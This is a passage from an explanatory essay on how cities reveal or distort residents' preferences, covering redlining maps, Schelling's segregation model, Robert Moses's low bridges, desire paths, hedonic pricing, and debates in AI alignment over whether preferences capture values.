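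The maps could still have influenced private lenders. The Metropole's *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (2023) points out that the federal board behind the mapping project held workshops for several hundred institutions and gave them instructions for drawing similar maps, so lenders could have learned the method without seeing HOLC's maps.

These findings are compatible, because Fishback and colleagues study two federal programmes in the 1930s, while Aaronson and colleagues measure what happened to neighbourhoods over decades. But if the FHA avoided mostly the same areas that HOLC coloured red, the estimate of the maps' effect may include some of the FHA's effect. *HOLC Maps* also notes that research on the maps' effects lacked a systematic account of how the mapmakers had drawn them. If the mapmakers used local knowledge that researchers don't have, the comparison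 boundaries may be less similar than they appear.

The dispute is mostly about which agency or document caused the harm, and it doesn't support the idea that Black families chose these neighbourhoods freely. Even if the 40 to 50% figure is correct, an observer can't attribute the rest of the gap to preference, because covenants and zoning also contributed.

### How mild preferences can separate a city

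Neighbourhoods can become segregated without force, or even a strong wish to live apart. The economist Thomas Schelling demonstrated this in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), and later in a version played with two kinds of coin on a chessboard. Each coin represents a household, and its neighbours are the coins on the eight surrounding squares. A household is content if more than a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise, it moves to an empty square where it would be content.

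Schelling begins by alternating the two kinds of coin across the board, leaving only the corners empty. Every household is content, and one in the middle has four of its eight neighbours of its own kind. He then removes 20 coins at random and adds five, so the board has 45 coins and 19 empty squares.

Suppose a household has lost two of its four similar neighbours. Only two of its remaining six neighbours are similar, which is exactly a third, so it moves. The similar neighbours it leaves behind each have one fewer similar neighbour, and some may now want to move too. Arrivals can also make neighbours of the other kind want to move. The moves continue until the board has separated into clusters. In a widely used computer version, households that want at least 30% of their neighbours to be similar end up with about 70% on average.

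All the households would have been content on the original mixed board, and none aimed for separation. An algorithm that treated the final, separated board as their goal would greatly overestimate their wish to live apart.

Schelling's model leaves out money, law and violence, and Schelling acknowledged that organised discrimination and income differences also cause segregation. The model shows that mild preferences can be enough to separate two groups, but not that they were the main cause in any real city. An observer can't identify the cause from a street map alone, because mild preferences, organised discrimination and income differences can all produce the same separation.

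| Explanation | Price of similar houses | What happens when barriers are removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force | The excluded group pays more, because it must compete for fewer houses | Excluded families move out if they can afford to |
| Strong preference for living apart | People pay extra to live among their own group | The groups stay separate |
| Mild preference | People pay little or nothing extra to live among their own group | Separate areas mostly stay separate, but a mixed area can stay mixed if few people leave at once |

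A city's history can also combine these explanations. Covenants may have separated two groups whose members had only mild preferences about their neighbours. After the covenants lost their force, the separation could continue because every household was content enough to stay.

### Robert Moses's low bridges

Observers sometimes suspect that an official had a structure built to keep people out. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner discusses the roughly 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York, built under Robert Moses, who controlled much of the state's public building from the 1920s. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were about twelve feet tall. Winner argues that Moses wanted to keep buses off the parkways, and with them the poor and Black people who depended on public transport. One result was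 that these groups had less access to Jones Beach, a public park that Moses had created. Winner relied on Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), which drew on an interview with one of Moses's colleagues.

The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that the low bridges had an ordinary explanation. Parkways were scenic roads for private cars, and the rules already banned buses and lorries from them. Higher bridges would have cost more without helping any vehicle allowed on the road. Low bridges were common on American parkways, and buses could take other roads to the beach. Joerges argued that the bridges are poor evidence of prejudice, though he did not claim that Moses was free of it.

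The structure can't settle this dispute over intention, because low bridges are likely on both accounts. Suppose an official who wanted to exclude bus passengers would build low bridges with probability 0.9, and one who only wanted a cheap, attractive road for cars would build them with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the low bridges are only weak evidence of an intention to exclude.

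Comparing the bridges with those on similar roads can help, as a comparison did with termite mounds. The historian Thomas Campanella measured bridges on one of Moses's parkways in 2017 and found an average clearance of about 108 inches, compared with about 122 and 123 inches on two other parkways near New York. This counts against the idea that Moses just followed the usual practice, but it doesn't rule out a local reason such as a tighter budget. The best evidence of racial intent is still the colleague's testimony to Caro. The colleague said Moses built low because a later government could easily change a law but not a bridge. If this is true, it answers Joerges's point that the ban on buses made low bridges unnecessary.

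The bridges keep tall buses off the parkways whatever Moses intended, so a planner who wants to run buses there needs to know the clearance. Judging Moses, however, requires the interview.

### Weights and wants

A city rarely reflects one person's wishes, but an observer could try to treat it as a compromise. Suppose a council divides an empty site between parking, which group A wants, and a garden, which group B wants. Let *p* be the share of the site used for parking. The council chooses *p* to maximise

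w(A) × a × ln(p) + w(B) × b × ln(1 − p)

Here *a* and *b* measure how strongly the two groups want their part of the site, and w(A) and w(B) are the weights the council gives them. The logarithm means that each extra square metre is worth less to a group than the one before. The best division makes the last square metre equally valuable on both sides:

w(A) × a / p = w(B) × b / (1 − p)

The observer sees that parking takes up 75% of the site. The equation then gives w(A) × a = 3 × w(B) × b, so the observer learns that one product is three times the other. This is consistent with very different cities:

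| Strength of wants (A, B) | Weights (A, B) | Parking built | Parking if both groups had equal weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 6, 1 | 75% | 33% |

In the last row, group B wants the garden twice as strongly as group A wants the parking, but the council gives A six times as much weight as B. If an AI system took the site as evidence of what residents want and copied it elsewhere, it would repeat the council's favouritism.

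More sites don't solve the problem if the same council divided them all in the same way, because doubling group A's weight and halving the strength of all its wants would leave every site unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann found that an observer similarly can't separate one person's wants from their competence by watching behaviour alone. If a group's weight is zero, the site contains no evidence of its wants. To separate wants from weights, the observer needs evidence that the council did not control.

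### Worn paths

A *desire path* is a track that people wear into the ground where planners provided no path. Suppose a paved path runs 40 metres along one side of a lawn and 30 metres along the next, and people have worn a 50-metre diagonal track across the grass. The track saves them 20 metres, or about 14 seconds of walking. The paved path is good evidence of what the planner decided, but the track is better evidence of what walkers want, because they made it when they could have used the paved path.

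People depart from official plans in buildings too. Homeowners often use garages for things other than parking, and in one study of the New York region, fewer than 13% of garage owners parked in theirs. The UCLA Center for Parking Policy cites research in which 37% of new single-family units were built without a permit, with higher shares in cities that had more regulatory barriers. Because owners who build without a permit risk a penalty, what they build is stronger evidence of what they want.

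However, a desire path overrepresents people who walk there every day and leaves out anyone who can't cross rough ground, such as most wheelchair users. It also exaggerates agreement, because later walkers tend to follow worn ground, which is easier to walk on. The physicist Dirk Helbing and colleagues showed in a 1997 model that this feedback can produce a shared trail that isn't anyone's most direct route. And people can wear a path only if it is easy to depart from the plan. A fence around the lawn would keep the grass intact without changing where anyone wanted to walk. Similarly, a Black family facing a racial covenant could not simply move in, so the neighbourhood would carry no trace of their wish to live there.

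### House prices

Economists estimate what people would pay for things that nobody sells separately, such as a quiet street. *Hedonic pricing* treats the price of a home as the sum of the prices of its features:

price = b₀ + b₁ × floor area + b₂ × parking spaces + b₃ × distance to a park + …

The analyst collects many sales and finds the values of *b* that fit them best. If two flats differ only in parking, and the one with a space rents for $1,700 a month while the other rents for $1,500, then the space is worth about $200 a month to a tenant who could have rented either. Estimates from real data are similar. Across the United States, renters whose homes come with a garage pay about 17% more, or $204 a month.

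Prices can also show when a rule is binding. In research on Los Angeles County described by the UCLA Center for Parking Policy, two economists used property sales to estimate the value of extra commercial parking. The extra parking cost about $21 per square foot more than it was worth, and the parking minimum appeared to be binding for 82% of commercial properties. This result is consistent with the evidence from repeal that many minimums require more parking than developers would choose, and the method works even where a city hasn't changed its rules.

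But prices also give more weight to the preferences of people with more money, who can bid more. A poor family might want a garden more than anything else it could buy and still lose it to a rich family that hardly cares.

Discrimination distorts prices further. Suppose a Black family in 1940 would pay $12,000 for a house with a covenant barring Black buyers, and the highest white bidder offers $10,000. The house sells for $10,000, and a hedonic model doesn't capture what the family would have paid. The excluded families compete for the few houses they are allowed to buy, which raises prices there, and an analyst using the model would infer that people liked those streets. Refusing mortgages lowers prices, because families who can offer only their savings bid less, and the analyst would infer that people disliked the neighbourhood. The lower house values that Aaronson and colleagues attribute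 to redlining could mislead an analyst in this way.

An analyst who knows about the discrimination can use these distortions as evidence. In *The Rise and Decline of the American Ghetto* (1999), the economists David Cutler, Edward Glaeser and Jacob Vigdor compared what Black and white households paid for housing and concluded that white people's collective efforts to exclude Black people had produced the segregation of the mid-twentieth century. But by 1990, white households were paying more than Black households to live in mostly white areas. These prices fit the predictions for segregation by force in the earlier period and by individual preference in the later one, though earlier exclusion may have produced the preferences of 1990.

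### Records of objection

Written records can preserve wants that left no mark on a city. A racial covenant is a clear statement of what the people who wrote it wanted, and lawsuits over covenants also record what the people they excluded wanted. J. D. and Ethel Shelley, a Black couple, bought a house in St. Louis in 1945 despite its covenant, and neighbours sued to remove them in a case that reached the Supreme Court as *Shelley v. Kraemer*. A map of St. Louis alone could not show that the couple wanted to live on that street, or that some of their neighbours wanted to stop them.

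People who object are rarely typical residents. Katherine Levine Einstein and colleagues (2019) studied the minutes of planning meetings in Massachusetts and found that the speakers were older than other residents, more likely to own their homes, and mostly opposed to new housing. People who might have moved into that housing were less likely to attend, since many lived elsewhere. An AI system that learned a town's preferences from its minutes would mostly learn what its established homeowners want.

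A lack of objections is even harder to interpret. People may stay silent because they are satisfied, because they expect to lose, or because they fear punishment. Silence is good evidence of consent only where objecting is safe and has some chance of success.

### When free choices don't express values

In the cases so far, someone else made the choice. Some researchers argue that even a person's free choices may not reflect what they value. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a list of preferences mixes values with impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and passing fads. Someone who puts work before relationships makes the same choices whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others.

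People may also adjust their preferences to what they can get. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites the economist Amartya Sen on this. A family that could never reach Jones Beach might stop wanting to go, and would then have no reason to wear a path, bid for a house nearby or complain to the council. The absence of all three would suggest that the family didn't mind, which would be correct about its present preferences.

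AI researchers often overlook the distinction. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

Defenders of preferences reply that the theory can be repaired. One proposal is to use *laundered* preferences, those a person would have after correcting for bias. Another is to ignore choices made under conditions such as addiction. A third is to give priority to *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A smoker who wishes they didn't want cigarettes has a preference for smoking and a meta-preference against wanting to.

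Edelman and colleagues object that these repairs depend on judgements that can't be derived from preferences. Somebody must decide what counts as a bias and which conditions make a choice unreliable. The objection is strong against laundering and excluding some choices, but weaker against meta-preferences, because the smoker makes the judgement. But social pressure or a lack of options can also shape a meta-preference. Edelman and colleagues instead propose representing values together with people's reasons for them. This would distinguish the ambitious worker from the pressured one, but they describe it as still mostly theoretical.

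Both approaches need information that structures rarely contain. A tenant in San Francisco might buy a car because her flat came with a parking space. The parked car is good evidence that she prefers having it to leaving the space empty. But it would be there whether she was glad of the freedom it gave her or wished she lived somewhere she could manage without it.
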